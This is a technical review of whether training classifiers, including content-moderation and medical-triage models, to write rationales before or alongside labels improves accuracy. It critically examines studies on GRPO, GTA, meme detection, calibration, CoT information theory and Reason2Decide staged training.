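Suppose the post about the bat is a threat, and the model answers "violating" three times and "allowed" once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The three correct answers get an advantage of 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answer less likely. Because the reward depends on the label, a long rationale no longer outweighs the label as it does in an unweighted cross-entropy loss.

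But GRPO applies the same advantage to the whole answer, so a bad rationale that happens to end in the right label also becomes more likely. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* points out that moderation has no equivalent of the compiler that checks a program, so there is no reliable way to verify the reasoning steps. The model also learns nothing from a post if all its answers get the same reward. A model that is almost always wrong on a kind of post will therefore improve slowly, which is a reason to fine-tune it on labels first.

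He et al. found that this preparation made a large difference. They used Reinforce++, a related algorithm that does not need a group of answers for each input. The table shows accuracy on the edit task before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Fine-tuning before RL | Test prompt | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rationale-first | 30.54 | 62.28 |
| Rationale-first | Rationale-first | 71.37 | 79.50 |
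| Label-only, then rationale-first | Rationale-first | 76.08 | 84.04 |
| Label-only | Rationale-first | 69.81 | 85.64 |
| Label-only | Label-first | 76.60 | 85.86 |

Rationale-first fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 11.4 points below the 82.74% baseline, and reinforcement learning recovered 8.1 of those points. Adding label-only fine-tuning as a first stage raised the rationale-first model to 84.04%, 1.3 points above the baseline. But the label-only model also improved with reinforcement learning and stayed 1.8 points ahead. That lead is about 42 test examples and could be sampling error.

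The rationales became shorter during reinforcement learning, which He and colleagues interpret as the model learning to drop unnecessary reasoning. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from writing shorter rationales, which would be a poor result for a platform whose reviewers need to read them.

A matched experiment on a different kind of task suggests that the gain doesn't come only from more training. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models on abductive reasoning, or finding the hypothesis that best explains a set of observations. One version imitated fixed rationales, and another learned from rewards for correct answers on the same pool of tasks. The version trained on rewards did better on every held-out task with one base model and on nine of eleven with another. No version was trained on labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning beats answering directly.

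### Guessing before thinking

In *GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the model guesses a label, writes a rationale and then gives a final label, which may differ from the guess. Cross-entropy trains the guess, and GRPO trains the rationale and the final label. For our post, the model could guess "allowed", cite the words "teach them a lesson" in its rationale and then answer "violating".

Suppose a share g of the guesses is correct. If the reasoning corrects a share c of the wrong guesses and spoils a share d of the right ones, the final accuracy is

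g(1 − d) + (1 − g)c

If 86% of the model's initial guesses are right (g = 0.86), reasoning helps only if the share of wrong guesses it corrects (c) is more than 0.86 / 0.14 ≈ 6.1 times the share of right guesses it changes to wrong ones (d). A model that corrects 20% of its wrong guesses and changes 2% of its right ones would reach 87.1% accuracy. If it changed 4% of its right ones, accuracy would fall to 85.4%, below that of its initial guesses.

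Zeng and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on four datasets, covering film reviews, requests to a voice assistant, emotions in tweets and news topics. GTA beat label-only fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.3 points, while GRPO without the guess scored below it in all 12, by 1.1 to 18.6 points. On film reviews with Qwen2.5, label-only fine-tuning scored 60.7%, GRPO 58.6% and GTA 61.6%.

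The supervised guess seems to account for most of GTA's lead over GRPO. When Zeng and colleagues trained the guess by reinforcement learning too, accuracy on the film reviews fell to 57.4%. GRPO still trailed GTA after about ten passes through the data.

The lead over label-only fine-tuning is much less certain. The smallest gain is one more news article classified correctly and the largest is 28 more film reviews, and Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs. All 12 comparisons show a gain, but they aren't independent because the three models share the same test sets. Zeng and colleagues also don't report test accuracy for the guess alone, so it's unclear whether the reasoning made the final answer more accurate than the guess.

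When the gradients of the two losses point in opposing directions, GTA also drops the cross-entropy loss for that step and keeps the reinforcement-learning loss. Unlike PCGrad, this rule leaves the label guess unprotected on the steps where it is most at risk. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the gradients conflicted or test the model without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

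### Rewarding the rationale as well as the label

In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect memes in which a harmless picture and a harmless caption combine into something harmful. They fine-tuned each model on labels alone, then used GRPO to train it to describe the image and text, interpret them together and give a verdict. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. A separate 4-billion-parameter model added up to 0.4 based on whether the rationale connected the picture with the caption, relied on evidence the rationale had described and supported the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, good reasoning earned only a quarter of this bonus.

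The table gives macro-F1 on their own test set.

| Model | Label-only fine-tuning | RL on the verdict | RL on the verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.4 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.5 | 85.3 | 90.6 |

Reinforcement learning with both rewards beat label-only fine-tuning for all three models, but the test set has only 96 memes, so each one is worth about a point. Rewarding the reasoning led to no more correctly classified memes for one model, about one more for another and about five more for InternVL3.

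The label-only scores may also be too low, for the same reason as in the edit experiment. Saha and colleagues appear to have tested the label-only models with the prompt that asks for reasoning. When Qwen2.5-VL was limited to a one-token label, it scored 91.6 instead of 88.4, which reduces the gain from 8.5 points to 5.3. On a set of COVID-19 memes, reinforcement learning raised its score with reasoning from 74.2 to 77.0, but the label-only model had scored 76.9 with a one-token answer.

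They also report that, when models were not trained on Facebook's Hateful Memes, the method improved results on unseen datasets in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. Models trained on Hateful Memes got worse on other datasets in seven of nine cases. A separate breakdown of the rewards shows InternVL3, trained on Saha and colleagues' own memes, falling from 57.7 to 53.9 on the other datasets. This conflicts with the reported improvement in all 27 comparisons, so the benefit on new kinds of memes is uncertain.

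### How much accuracy rationale-first training recovers

A classifier that writes its rationale before the label can match the accuracy of label-only fine-tuning. Na's Llama model did so without reinforcement learning, and He and colleagues' model did so after label-only fine-tuning, rationale-first fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The successful schemes that use reinforcement learning all train directly on labels, either before the reinforcement learning or through a supervised guess. Without such training, GRPO fell short of label-only fine-tuning in all of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons.

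There is much less evidence that writing the rationale first makes a classifier more accurate than it could otherwise be. GTA and the meme experiments measured their gains against label-only models that had no reinforcement learning, so those gains combine the effects of the rationale and the extra training. When He and colleagues gave a label-only model the same kind of training, it slightly outperformed the rationale-first model. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) cites a similar result for image classification, where reinforcement learning could work better without written reasoning than with it, especially in smaller models. For a platform that needs accurate labels and a rationale for reviewers, label-first output is the safer choice, unless the rationale-first model beats a label-only model given the same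 reinforcement learning.

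## How the content of rationales helps or misleads

When the output order allows a written rationale to change the label, the rationale's content determines whether the change is for the better. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Chiwei Zhu and colleagues compared rationale-first with label-only training on 18 datasets. Rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of them but raised it by more than 40 points on arithmetic. The paper appeared in 2025, but the original work dates from January 2024, so most of its models are now old.

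### Eighteen datasets with and without rationales

The datasets cover arithmetic word problems, common-sense questions, sentiment and topic classification, paraphrase detection, natural language inference and two tests of how well a model reads words in context. Zhu and colleagues built a training set of 20,000 examples for each dataset. GPT-3.5 had up to ten attempts per input to write a rationale and an answer without seeing the correct answer. The researchers kept only rationales that ended in the correct answer, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B twice with the same settings, once on the rationale followed by the answer and once on the answer alone.

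The answer to each test question was the most common of ten sampled answers. This should have favoured the rationale-first model, because a vote over ten rationales approximates a sum over all possible rationales better than a single rationale does. Accuracy still fell on most tasks.

The datasets where accuracy rose included all four arithmetic sets and two sets of school science questions. Zhu and colleagues give exact changes for three tasks. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and by 0.2 on CR, which asks whether a product review is positive or negative. It rose by 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

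Zhu and colleagues then searched over learning rates and numbers of epochs for these three tasks. The drop on QQP shrank to 4.7 points, so about half of the original drop came from the training settings. The change on CR was −0.6 points, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs. The gain on GSM8K stayed at 50.9 points.

The overall pattern held in other checks. Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with Qwen-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, and with every model, rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks. The same happened when LLaMA-3.1-70B or GPT-4o-mini wrote the rationales. New prompts written by two other people didn't turn any loss into a gain, and neither did training on several tasks at once.

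Results for newer models are mixed. Su and colleagues found large losses, but *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* reported little or no loss.

The training rationales in Zhu and colleagues' study were good by one measure, their helpfulness for reaching the correct answer. GPT-4o judged 360 of them, 20 per dataset, and called only one unhelpful, and a human reviewer overruled that judgment. That rationale was for a review whose writer found one program so easy to use that another, bundled program was unnecessary. It listed the easy program as a positive point and the unused one as a negative point, and concluded "negative". GPT-4o rated it unhelpful on the grounds that not needing a program isn't a complaint about it. The filter had kept the rationale because its answer was correct, regardless of whether the reasoning supported it.

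### Calibration

Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They took the share of the ten answers that agreed with the winning answer as the model's confidence, sorted the test examples into ten bins by confidence, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of examples in bin m and N is the total. Suppose all ten answers agree on 800 posts, of which 90% are labelled correctly, and seven agree on another 200, of which 65% are labelled correctly. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, and a perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

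Training with rationales gave a lower ECE than label-only training on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where ECE improved most, four of them arithmetic, it averaged 0.506 after label-only training and 0.059 after training with rationales. Before any fine-tuning, the model averaged 0.105 when prompted to write rationales. The label-only model evidently kept giving the same wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

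Zhu and colleagues suggest that a label-only model can keep lowering its loss on examples it already gets right by becoming more confident, while a model trained on long rationales still has other things to learn. Repetition in their training sets may have made this worse, because GSM8K has only about 7,500 training problems and a set of 20,000 examples must repeat them. Over three epochs, the label-only model would have seen each answer about eight times, whereas repeated problems in the other training set could have different rationales.

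Calibration shows little sign of improvement in the two classification tasks with exact figures. ECE improved by 0.003 on CR and worsened by 0.032 on QQP. After the search over settings, it improved by 0.010 on CR and worsened by 0.004 on QQP.

Across the 18 tasks, the change in calibration followed the change in accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.97:

improvement in ECE = 0.748 × change in accuracy + 0.046

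By this line, calibration also worsens on tasks where accuracy falls by more than about six points. Zhu and colleagues attribute the link to task difficulty, but some of the link follows from the definition of expected calibration error (ECE). If a model is always 100% confident, its ECE equals its error rate, so each point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by a point.

### Predicting the gain from task difficulty

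The arithmetic results suggest that rationales help most on hard tasks. Zhu and colleagues tried to turn this into a forecast, using two measures of difficulty. One is the average length of the rationales that the original LLaMA-2 writes for a task, and the other is the accuracy of the label-only model:

change in accuracy = 0.0029 × rationale length − 0.5567

change in accuracy = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × label-only accuracy

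The paper's accuracy formula has a plus sign that should evidently be a minus. As printed, it would predict a gain of at least 67 points on every task, including the 11 that got worse, but the plotted data show the largest gains where label-only accuracy is lowest. With a minus sign, the predicted gain reaches zero at a label-only accuracy of about 84%. A task with 20% label-only accuracy should gain 51 points, and one with 95% should lose nine.

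The length formula crosses zero at about 192, but the paper gives no unit. The unit is probably characters, because Zhu and colleagues list an average length of 231 for GPT-3.5's rationales on a word-meaning task, while rationales for the same task average 55 tokens in another of their experiments. If so, the formula crosses zero at about 35 words.

Rationale length does not reliably predict the change in accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.71 for rationales written by LLaMA-2 but 0.001 for those written by GPT-3.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's training data, which may have included similar problems.

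They also compared the length of GPT-3.5's rationales with an established measure, V-usable information, which estimates how much information about the label a given type of model can extract from the input. The correlation was 0.895, but its direction appears to be wrong. Less usable information should mean a harder dataset, yet in their table GSM8K has the most and a film-review sentiment task has the least.

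Label-only accuracy looks like a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.93 in strength, but the same number appears on both sides of the formula. The change in accuracy is the rationale-first score minus the label-only score. Adding the label-only score back to both sides gives

rationale-first accuracy = 0.673 + 0.197 × label-only accuracy

As label-only accuracy rises from 20% to 95%, the predicted rationale-first accuracy rises only from 71% to 86%, so the formula mostly describes a model that scores in that range on every task. Subtracting a widely varying label-only score from a nearly constant rationale-first score automatically gives a difference that correlates strongly with the label-only score.

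Zhu and colleagues report that both formulas also held on two further datasets, coin flips and sentences from film reviews. But the formulas fail badly on Shi and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model. The model's label-only score on a set of Chinese linguistics tasks was 57.8, so the accuracy formula predicts that rationale-first training would add 21 points, but the model lost 12. On reading comprehension that requires common sense, the formula predicts a gain of 22 points, but the model lost 15. Label-only accuracy can be low because the model is small or the labels are inconsistent, and a rationale doesn't necessarily help with either.

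### Blank rationales and 100 errors

To find out what caused the losses, Zhu and colleagues replaced every rationale with a row of numbered placeholder tokens as long as the average rationale. Accuracy returned to about the label-only level on all three tasks they tested: QQP, the word-meaning task and Winogrande, which asks which of two people or things fits a gap in a sentence. They conclude that the meaning of the rationales did the harm, rather than the format or the extra computation.

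The experiment rules out the format as the cause of the drop in accuracy, but blanking the rationales removes more than their meaning. The row of placeholders is the same for every input, so the model soon learns to write it perfectly and the rationale loss falls almost to zero. That loss then no longer dilutes the label loss or pulls the parameters away from values that suit the labels. Exposure bias also disappears, because the model reads the same row at test time as in training. Any of these changes could explain the recovery in accuracy.

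A better control would use fluent text that varies between inputs but doesn't fit them. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which rationales placed before the answer worked better with their original questions than with other questions. This supports the idea that a rationale's match to its input matters, but it doesn't explain why matching rationales can still do worse than none.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues cut a rationale off after each token and had the model answer 100 times from each cutoff. In the example they plot, the share of correct answers fluctuated for most of the rationale and then jumped at a single point. It would have risen steadily if each step had settled part of the problem.

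They also examined 100 cases where the rationale-first model was wrong and the label-only model was right. The table lists the four types of error they found.

| Fault in the rationale | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable | 57% | Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late. The rationale picks Hunter as the late riser. |
| Off-topic | 18% | Sun Microsystems, a computer company, postpones a conference. The rationale discusses business decisions and chooses "business" instead of "science and technology". |
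| Trivial | 23% | A question asks which position a baseball player played. The rationale restates it and chooses "entity" instead of "human being". |
| Sound, but the answer contradicts it | 2% | The rationale points to Adam, and the model answers Joseph. |

Three-quarters of these rationales were unreasonable or off-topic, which fits the idea that bad rationales lead to bad labels. But a rationale for a wrong label will usually look bad, even if the model's label was already fixed before it wrote the rationale. The sample also leaves out cases where the rationale-first model was right and the label-only model was wrong, so it can't show whether bad rationales are less common when the rationale-first model labels correctly.

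The Sun Microsystems and baseball examples point to a different problem, where a rationale that argues from the ordinary meaning of the words may lead the model away from the dataset's labeling conventions. A reader could reasonably call the conference story business news, but the "correct" label follows a convention of the dataset. A label-only model can learn such conventions from thousands of examples. Moderation policies have similar conventions. If a platform bans every call to bring a weapon, even as a joke, a rationale that weighs whether the writer was joking could produce the wrong label.

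Shi and colleagues suggest that rationales also hurt by over-analyzing the text. Many language tasks depend on a few key words, but a rationale tends to go through the whole text, which gives a small model more chances to misread something. Their results offer limited support for this. Before fine-tuning, their 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 24.0 with or without a rationale, so on average the extra analysis did no harm at that stage.

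Better rationales might reduce these errors. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found that rationales written by T5 were less useful for training than those written by crowd workers. Models have since become much better writers, and Shi and colleagues tested ways of prompting a newer one. When they gave it a wrong label, its rationales became repetitive and incoherent. Worked examples in the prompt made the rationales wordier and less varied, while a definition of each label made them more complete and more faithful to the text. Despite this work on the prompt, their rationale-first models still scored well below models trained only on labels.

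Giving the rationale writer the correct label is also risky. Alderete and colleagues cite another 2026 preprint in which training on reasoning written to reach a known answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 points on the hardest problems. A model given the answer can skip the steps needed to find it, and a student trained on its rationales then doesn't learn those steps.

### Rationales that improved ratings of conversations

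Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, report that rationales helped in every comparison, and that even some random words helped. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA to rate conversations from 1 to 5 on how natural, comprehensive and on-topic the responses were. For the training data, three models each rated every conversation using four prompts, giving 12 ratings and 12 rationales per conversation. The researchers used the average rating as the target and had one of the three models merge the 12 rationales into a single rationale. Each of the six datasets had 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing.

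On the test conversations, the loss on the rating was lower with rationales in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The squared error of the rating after one epoch was lower in 17 and tied in one. When Shah and colleagues trained on a mixture of the six datasets, rationales reduced the average squared error for naturalness by 30%, from 0.0180 to 0.0125. The error also fell by a third on 500 conversations rated by human experts, so the model hadn't just become better at copying the models that wrote its training data.

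Rationales that justified the rating worked about as well as those that explained how confident the rater was in it, and using both kinds together brought no clear further gain. The first 25 to 50 words of a rationale were enough for most of the benefit. Most rationales opened with an overall verdict on the response, so the model was largely learning to restate the rating in words.

To test whether the meaning of rationales mattered, Shah and colleagues replaced them with random words. Words from a dictionary gave little or no improvement, and on some datasets the error was slightly higher than with label-only training. Words drawn at random from the real rationales lowered the error on every dataset. When the researchers drew these words in proportion to their frequency, the average error was 0.0163, a reduction about 30% as large as the one from real rationales.

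The words from real rationales probably helped because they still carried information about the task. A model that learns to predict words such as "natural", "tone" and "repetitive" after a rating is learning what the ratings are about. Drawing words only from rationales for the same rating worked better than drawing them from all rationales, which supports this explanation, as do the small losses from shuffling rationales in Wadhwa and colleagues' label-first experiments. Shah and colleagues instead interpret the benefit as regularization, meaning that noise in the training target keeps the model from overfitting, but dictionary words are also noise and barely helped.

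Some of the improvement may again come from a poorly tuned baseline. Shah and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and report no repeated runs. The label-only models often began to overfit after the first epoch, which suggests that their settings were not ideal. However, the squared errors above were measured at the end of that epoch, before this overfitting began.

### Whether the two studies conflict

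Zhu and colleagues found that rationales usually hurt outside arithmetic, while Shah and colleagues found that they almost always help. The table compares the two studies with Alderete and colleagues' prompt-safety experiment, which also tested text without content.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Alderete and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output order | Rationale-first | Apparently label-first | Label-first |
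| Base model | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B with LoRA | 400-million-parameter model with LoRA |
| Training examples | 20,000 per task | 10,000 per dataset | 29,000 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Loss and error of a rating | Balanced accuracy |
| Text without content | About the same as label-only | Little or no gain | No gain |
| Real rationales | Worse on 11 of 18 tasks | Lower error | 4.0 points higher |

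All three studies found that text without content made little difference to the labels. Real rationales made the labels worse in most of Zhu and colleagues' tasks and better in the other two studies. These results are compatible if the content of rationales helps when it only shapes the model's parameters and often hurts when the label has to depend on what the model writes.

Shah and colleagues recommend training with rationales even when the deployed model won't need to write them. This is easiest if the rating comes before the rationale, though they don't explicitly state the output order.

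Besides output order, the studies differ in their models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, and in what they measured. Suppose the correct rating is 4, and rationales move a model's prediction from 2 to 3. The squared error falls from 4 to 1, but the prediction is still wrong, so accuracy doesn't change. Loss can also fall because a model becomes less overconfident, even if it gets no more answers right. Shah and colleagues' results therefore don't show that rationales would have raised accuracy on Zhu and colleagues' tasks, even in a label-first format.

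Zhu and colleagues trained only models that write the rationale before the label, so their results do not show that the rationales were useless as training material. Training models to write the same rationales after the label, on the same 18 datasets, would show how much of the loss came from the rationales' content and how much from the order.

### When a rationale reduces the examples needed

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, offer a theory of how much a model can learn from rationales. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. They treat learning as a search through a set of candidate rules, one of which is correct. Each rule assigns every input both a label and a rationale. The learner discards any rule that doesn't match a training example in both. Rationales help because they can rule out a wrong rule even when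 it gives the right label.

Suppose a moderation rule gives the wrong label to 5% of posts. A learner that sees only labels will need about 20 posts, on average, to detect that the rule is wrong. But the rule may also label other posts correctly for bad reasons, for example by flagging every post that mentions a bat. If its label or its rationale differs from the correct one on half of all posts, a learner that also sees the correct rationales will need only two posts on average.

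The theory measures this advantage with a quantity called CoT information. For a wrong rule, it is

I = −log(share of inputs on which both the label and the rationale match the correct ones)

For a target error ε, Altabaa and colleagues take the smallest value of I among all rules whose label error is above ε, because the rule that is hardest to tell from the correct one sets the pace. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, that no rule with too high an error survives, the learner needs at most

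(log(number of rules) + log(1/δ)) / I

examples. With 1,000 candidate rules and 99% certainty, the top of this fraction is 11.5. If every rule with more than 5% label error also differs in its label or rationale on at least half of all posts, I is 0.69 and 17 posts are enough. The same calculation with labels alone gives a value of 0.051 in place of I, and requires 225.

The more closely a rationale is tied to the rule behind the label, the fewer training examples a learner needs. Rationales unrelated to the labels don't reduce the number at all, but if each one spells out the whole rule, a single example is enough. In one simulation, Altabaa and colleagues had a learner identify a simple machine that reads a string of ten symbols, moves from state to state and accepts or rejects the string. The rationale was the sequence of states. In theory, seeing it would cut the number of examples needed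 about 600-fold, and the measured reduction was between 100- and 1,000-fold. For another type of rule, the predicted reduction was sixfold and the measured one was about fivefold.

These simulations resemble arithmetic more than moderation. Each step in a calculation depends on the one before, and a wrong method usually produces wrong steps, so seeing the correct steps helps rule it out. In sentiment classification, many rules could produce the same remark about a review's tone, so the remark rules out few of them. The theory also concerns how many examples are needed, and 20,000 labels may already be enough to learn sentiment but not arithmetic. Both points fit Zhu and colleagues' results.

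In this setting, rationales can never increase the number of examples needed, because adding a rationale can only make a wrong rule easier to catch. The guarantee requires that one of the candidate rules reproduces every label and every rationale exactly. Free-text rationales break this condition because two writers can justify the same label in different words, a model can write a different rationale each time, and some rationales are wrong.

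Even moderate noise makes the learner that discards rules likely to discard the correct one. If 20% of the training rationales differ from what the correct rule would produce, there is only a 0.8¹⁷ chance, or about 2%, that the learner keeps that rule through the 17 posts that were enough without noise.

Altabaa and colleagues therefore also analyse a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mismatches, counting an example as a mismatch if either the label or the rationale is wrong. This learner can do worse with rationales than without them. In their example, one rule gets every label right, but no rule reproduces any of the rationales. Every example is then a mismatch for every rule, so the learner may not pick the rule with perfect labels, which it would find if it ignored the rationales.

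With noisy data, then, rationales help only if rules that reproduce them better also tend to predict the labels better. A fine-tuned model is slightly better off than the learner in the example, since cross-entropy gives partial credit for a nearly correct rationale, but it can still use capacity on wording unrelated to the label. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that future methods balance the two kinds of error, which is what a loss weight does. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) also shows, in a simplified model of linear regression, that adding reasoning steps to the training data can at first make long reasoning less accurate.

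For a moderation model, the theory favours rationales that name the policy clause and the words that trigger it, in a fixed form. A rationale such as "Threat of violence: 'bring a bat', 'teach them a lesson'" leaves little room for differences in wording, and a model that flags posts for the wrong reason would often name the wrong clause. A general remark that the post seems hostile would fit almost any rule that flags the post.

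## Training in stages

In staged training, a model learns rationales and labels in successive phases, each with its own targets or loss weights. The most direct test of this approach uses notes from nurses' telephone triage. On these notes, T5-Base reached a macro-F1 of 57.10 with label-only fine-tuning and at most 54.53 with the separate prompts of *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. The two-stage method in *Reason2Decide* reached 59.92, which more than recovers the loss. It is harder to establish which part of the method caused the gain.

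### How Reason2Decide works

In stage 1, the model reads an input and learns to write its rationale. No label appears in the prompt or as a separate target. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss becomes the starting point for stage 2.

Stage 2 trains the model on two prompts together. The model predicts the label from the input in one, and writes the rationale from the input and a supplied label in the other. As in e-SNLI, the label loss has weight α and the rationale loss has weight 1 − α. α rises from 0 to 0.7 over the first 5% of the steps and then stays there, so stage 2 begins as a continuation of stage 1.

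The label in the rationale prompt changes too. At first it is always the correct one. At test time, though, the model has to justify its own prediction, which may be wrong, and this mismatch is a form of exposure bias. Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy for sequences in 2015, called scheduled sampling, which gradually replaces the correct earlier tokens in training with tokens the model has produced. Reason2Decide does the same with whole labels. In a run of T steps, the chance that the rationale prompt at step t contains the predicted label is 0 for the first 0.05T steps, and after that

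π = min(0.9, (t − 0.05T) / 0.60T)

For a run of 10,000 steps, the maximum that *Distilling Step-by-Step!* allowed for T5-Base, the schedule looks like this:

| Step | Label weight α | Rationale prompts with the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 250 | 0.35 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 3,500 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 5,900 and later | 0.7 | 90% |

The ceiling of 90% keeps some correct labels in the mix, to limit the damage from wrong predictions.

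Many of these swaps change nothing because the predicted label is often correct. If the model labels 90% of its training examples correctly, only 9% of the rationale prompts contain a wrong label, even at the maximum swap rate. The target rationale stays the same when the label is wrong. If our moderation model predicts "allowed" for the threatening post about bringing a bat, the prompt contains that label, but the target still describes a call to bring weapons. This trains the model to disregard a wrong label, which is nearly the opposite of learning to explain its own predictions.

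### Results on three medical datasets

The triage notes come from a telephone health service in Alberta, Canada. The model picks one of 12 recommendations, ranging from home care to calling an ambulance. The dataset has about 171,000 notes for training and 9,700 for testing. A language model wrote the rationales after seeing each note and its correct recommendation. PubMedQA contains yes/no/maybe questions about biomedical research. BioASQ contains yes/no questions in the same field, with only 1,209 for training and 82 for testing.

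The table gives macro-F1 as a mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Dataset | Model | Label-only | Separate prompts, checkpoint by loss | Separate prompts, checkpoint by F1 | Reason2Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | T5-Small | 52.69 ± 0.86 | 52.73 ± 0.99 | 52.09 ± 0.50 | 55.88 ± 0.01 |
| Triage | T5-Base | 57.10 ± 1.15 | 53.26 ± 0.89 | 54.53 ± 2.63 | 59.92 ± 0.42 |
| Triage | T5-Large | 56.85 ± 7.21 | 58.09 ± 0.77 | 59.43 ± 1.07 | 60.58 ± 0.46 |
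| PubMedQA | T5-Small | 52.18 ± 0.07 | 53.63 ± 0.07 | 53.63 ± 0.57 | 55.02 ± 0.16 |
| PubMedQA | T5-Base | 57.31 ± 0.16 | 57.69 ± 0.25 | 58.16 ± 0.11 | 58.10 ± 0.22 |
| PubMedQA | T5-Large | 59.60 ± 0.26 | 59.74 ± 0.26 | 59.92 ± 0.21 | 60.28 ± 0.05 |
| BioASQ | T5-Small | 64.81 ± 2.09 | 40.47 ± 2.14 | 66.02 ± 1.19 | 67.57 ± 2.26 |
| BioASQ | T5-Base | 53.70 ± 12.29 | 59.99 ± 13.58 | 66.28 ± 0.54 | 68.02 ± 2.19 |
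| BioASQ | T5-Large | 66.80 ± 2.64 | 44.55 ± 4.19 | 65.73 ± 2.15 | 66.58 ± 4.57 |

On triage, Reason2Decide beat label-only fine-tuning by 2.8 points with T5-Base. That is about four times the standard error of the difference, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the error. The 3.2-point gain with T5-Small is equally unlikely to be due to chance. With T5-Large, the label-only runs varied by more than the gain, and at least one of them probably trained poorly.

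The evidence for the loss that staging is supposed to repair is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Only T5-Base clearly did worse with separate prompts. T5-Small scored about the same, and T5-Large scored higher. Even for T5-Base, the 2.6-point loss with the better checkpoint rule is within the range of seed noise, because those runs had a standard deviation of 2.63. Only the 3.8-point loss with checkpoints chosen by validation loss is clearly larger than the noise.

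Macro-F1 is also noisy here. The rarest recommendation has only 239 training notes. If it is equally rare in the test set, about 14 test notes determine a twelfth of the score. Raising F1 on that class from 0.5 to 0.7 would alone add 1.7 points to macro-F1.

On PubMedQA, separate prompts matched or beat label-only fine-tuning for every model size and under both checkpoint rules. Staging added another 1.4 points for T5-Small but only 0.4 for T5-Large and nothing for T5-Base, so it can evidently help even when there is no lost accuracy to recover.

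With T5-Large on BioASQ, Reason2Decide scored 66.58 and label-only fine-tuning scored 66.80. Their accuracy differed by two answers out of 246, across three runs of the 82 questions. That is too few questions to rank the methods, since an accuracy near 73% has a 95% confidence interval of about ten points either way. It is also too few to rank them with T5-Base, where Reason2Decide scored 14 points higher. The label-only runs with T5-Base were very unstable, and the gain in accuracy was 6.1 points, or five questions per run.

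The researchers also trained T5-Small on 12% of the triage notes with rationales from three sources: the nurses' shorthand, the same shorthand edited into full sentences, and a language model. Label-only fine-tuning scored 48.78. Reason2Decide scored 50.76 with the shorthand, 51.14 with the edited version and 50.06 with the language model's rationales. Separate prompts with checkpoints chosen by F1 scored 48.01, 47.48 and 49.69 in the same order.

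The comparison favors Reason2Decide, though the paper presents the result as robustness to the source of the rationales. Stage 1 always used the language model's rationales, so in the two nurse conditions Reason2Decide learned from two sets of rationales and the baseline from one. Where both methods used the same rationales, Reason2Decide led by only 0.37 points, less than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.58. On the full dataset, again with the same rationales for both, the lead with T5-Small was a convincing 3.8 points.

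### When validation loss picks the wrong checkpoint

The largest effect in the table comes from how the checkpoint was chosen, not from staging. With T5-Small on BioASQ, separate prompts scored 40.47 when the researchers kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and 66.02 when they kept the one with the highest validation macro-F1.

A model would get such a low macro-F1 by giving nearly every question the same answer. Those runs averaged 65.0% accuracy, and if 65% of the answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a macro-F1 of 39.4. Validation loss had apparently selected a model that could barely do the task. The two rules differed much less in accuracy than in macro-F1, by 6.1 points.

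Token dilution could cause this, but it can't on its own explain why the T5-Base and T5-Large checkpoints chosen by loss produced no rationales in the BioASQ tests. With 1,209 training questions, the validation loss may have reached its minimum before the models had learned either task.

The rule mattered much less on the larger datasets, changing macro-F1 by at most 1.3 points on triage and 0.5 points on PubMedQA. On a small dataset, therefore, an ordinary engineering choice can produce a difference like the 25-point gap, which can be mistaken for a large effect of rationales.

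### Why scheduled sampling might improve the labels

The researchers removed parts of Reason2Decide one at a time and retrained T5-Base:

| Version | Triage, macro-F1 | BioASQ, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.92 | 68.02 |
| Without stage 1 | 58.25 | 65.99 |
| Without scheduled sampling | 57.28 | 68.06 |
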